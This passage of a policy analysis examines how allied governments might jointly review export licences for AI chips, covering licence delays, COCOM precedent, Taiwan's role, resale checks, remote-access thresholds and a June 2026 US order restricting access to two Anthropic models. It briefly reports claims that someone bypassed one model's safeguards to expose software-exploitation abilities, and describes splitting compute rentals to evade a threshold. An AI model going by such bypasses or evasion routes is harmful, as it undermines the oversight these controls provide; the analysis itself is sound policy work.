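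Some applicants wait much longer than the average. Some of the council's members had applications pending for one to two years, and most said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. In the CSIS survey, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for firms whose main markets included China and 135 for the others. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and dissatisfied companies were probably more likely to reply. Its results are still compatible with BIS's figures, because BIS's average excludes undecided applications and chip companies have harder cases than most exporters. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that even licences for chips going to allies took 76 days in the first half of 2025.

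If joint review began after BIS had finished and took the full 32 days, an average American application would take 94 days instead of 62, and one that now takes 210 days would take 242. If joint review added 40 days, as COCOM review did on average, the average application would take 102 days. The legal limit of 90 days would not prevent this, because time spent in multilateral review does not count toward it. If both reviews ran at the same time, a 32-day joint review could finish within the 62 days BIS takes on average.

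Allied exporters might lose more time. In early 2026 Britain closed 66% of standard applications in its newer licensing system within 20 working days, and 92% within 60. American firms in the CSIS survey thought most allied governments finished licence reviews within 60 calendar days. If Washington took another 62 days to review a Dutch case, the exporter would wait about twice as long as before.

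COCOM's record suggests that a department can process ordinary applications quickly and still hold up a partner's most sensitive ones. In 1977 only 1,291 American licence applications took 90 days or more, a small share of the total, yet the United States missed both COCOM deadlines in most of the cases it reviewed early that year. A rule that treated silence as consent would help, like the one that applies when one EU state consults another about goods on the latter's territory. But a government with doubts might then object to more sales just to gain time.

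### Confidential business data

A licence application identifies the buyer and the product, and often gives the quantity and price. Japan would receive ASML's applications, and the Netherlands would receive those of ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. Companies guard such information carefully. Even in CSIS's anonymous survey, 35% of respondents did not give the value of their delayed exports, because it was proprietary or unknown to them.

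A licence application sent for joint review could omit the price, which has little bearing on the security risk, but it would have to include the buyer and the product's performance. In a market with two or three sellers, those details may be enough for a competitor to recognise the deal. Some COCOM members increased this risk by asking their own industries for technical advice. A new group could instead employ its own engineers and bar them from working for the companies concerned for some years after they leave.

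When ASML services a machine in a Chinese factory, the fault records may show how the machine works and what the factory makes with it, which intelligence agencies would find useful. A Chinese customer that expected six governments to read these records might give ASML less information or try to repair the machine itself.

### Taiwan's place in the group

A group without Taiwan would lack the government with direct authority over TSMC. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and none of the other five governments has formal diplomatic relations with it. An informal group like COCOM, which had no treaty, would avoid part of this problem because it would not have to settle whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

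China could still punish the other members for giving Taiwan a seat. The Netherlands or Germany might then face retaliation over Taiwan's status as well as over chip exports, so either might prefer to leave Taiwan out.

Taiwan could follow the group's rules without joining, much as its trade agreement already commits it to following American ones. Like COCOM's cooperating countries, it would have no vote. It would have more reason than they did to object, because chips sold to China might strengthen armed forces that threaten Taiwan, while TSMC might lose business if the group refused a sale.

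A full vote would let Taiwan block an American sale to China. Washington might hesitate to grant that, since a Taiwanese veto could upset US negotiations with Beijing. As a compromise, Taiwan could see and comment on licence applications for chips made on its territory, but not vote on them. If the chips left directly from Taiwan, it could still refuse its own export licence, which would give it something close to a veto.

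### Resale after delivery

All three procedures concentrate on the decision before shipment, but resale happens later. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,786 checks on delivered goods of every kind, about six for every hundred applications it processed in calendar 2025. An inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but the owner could move them the following week.

Under consultation, six governments could share inspections and tell one another about missing chips as easily as under joint review. A veto would add some pressure, because a member could block a sale until the buyer accepted regular inspections.

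A strict no-undercut rule could be more useful after a diversion than before one. Suppose inspectors find that 2,000 of the 10,000 chips are missing, and BIS refuses the company's next order. The refusal is a weak punishment if the company can buy similar chips from a partner country. If the partners must refuse too, the company risks losing all its legal supplies from the group. The rule would also have to cover the company's owners, or they could order through another firm.

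### Remote use of chips

The November rule also covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other listed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked sites. An H200 scores 15,840, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The 10,000 chips in the Malaysian example total 158 million, about 13 times the threshold.

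The requirement can apply long after delivery. If the Malaysian company first serves local hospitals and later rents most of its chips to a Chinese AI developer, it needs a licence at that point. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, 90 days after the rule's start on 19 November. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

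This gives a reviewing committee an application to consider where there might have been none before, but the operator applies to the US government. A data centre in Osaka that rents chips to a Chinese customer exports no goods, and Japanese law may not require a licence for the service. The US government would then hold the only application. Japan could ask to comment on it, but would have no decision of its own to submit to the group. For members to review applications as equals, each would need a similar threshold in its own law.

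Partners might also have to consult the Treasury and the National Security Council, as well as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

A customer could evade the threshold by renting 700 H200s from each of several unconnected companies, each of which would stay below the limit if it had no other customers from the listed countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers already record how many chips their customers use and for how long, which could help governments add up the totals. Software has also identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that result came from cooperative systems, and accuracy falls if a customer spreads the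 work across providers. Sharing providers' records within the group would probably catch more evasion than voting on each data centre.

### Licensing access to a model

Most users never receive a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict this kind of access. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski considered this the first such use.

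On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including those in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski's account of these events agrees with Anthropic's own, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

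The two accounts differ on how serious the underlying problem was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and exposed unrestricted abilities to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic describes the discovery by Amazon researchers as minor. It says several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested.

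The Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a licence "is no longer required". Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, with stricter safeguards, and promised the government earlier access to some future models for testing.

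The government still has the power to issue such an order, though its legal basis is uncertain. Soon after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, because a user sees neither the weights nor the source code and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Handing over the weights would be easier to classify as an export. At least one company sued over the order in June.

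Licensing model weights may also raise free speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Such protections would be hard to reconcile with a committee in which a foreign government could secretly stop an American developer from publishing its weights.

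The June order showed a limit of joint review. Allies wanted access to an American product, and a veto would only have let them block its export. Consultation might have given them some warning, or a chance to seek exemptions for their hospitals and cybersecurity agencies. But the United States withdrew the controls after 18 days, the same amount of time COCOM gave its members to make a first decision on a request.

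The order had also come in a private letter to one company. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security. A duty to consult partners about licence applications would therefore miss some important decisions unless it also covered these letters.

France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A government with this worry needs a promise of supply, such as a notice period before any restriction or a standing exemption for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating such guarantees. The group could go further and require unanimous agreement before one member cut off another's access, but the United States would be unlikely to accept that for a model it considered dangerous.
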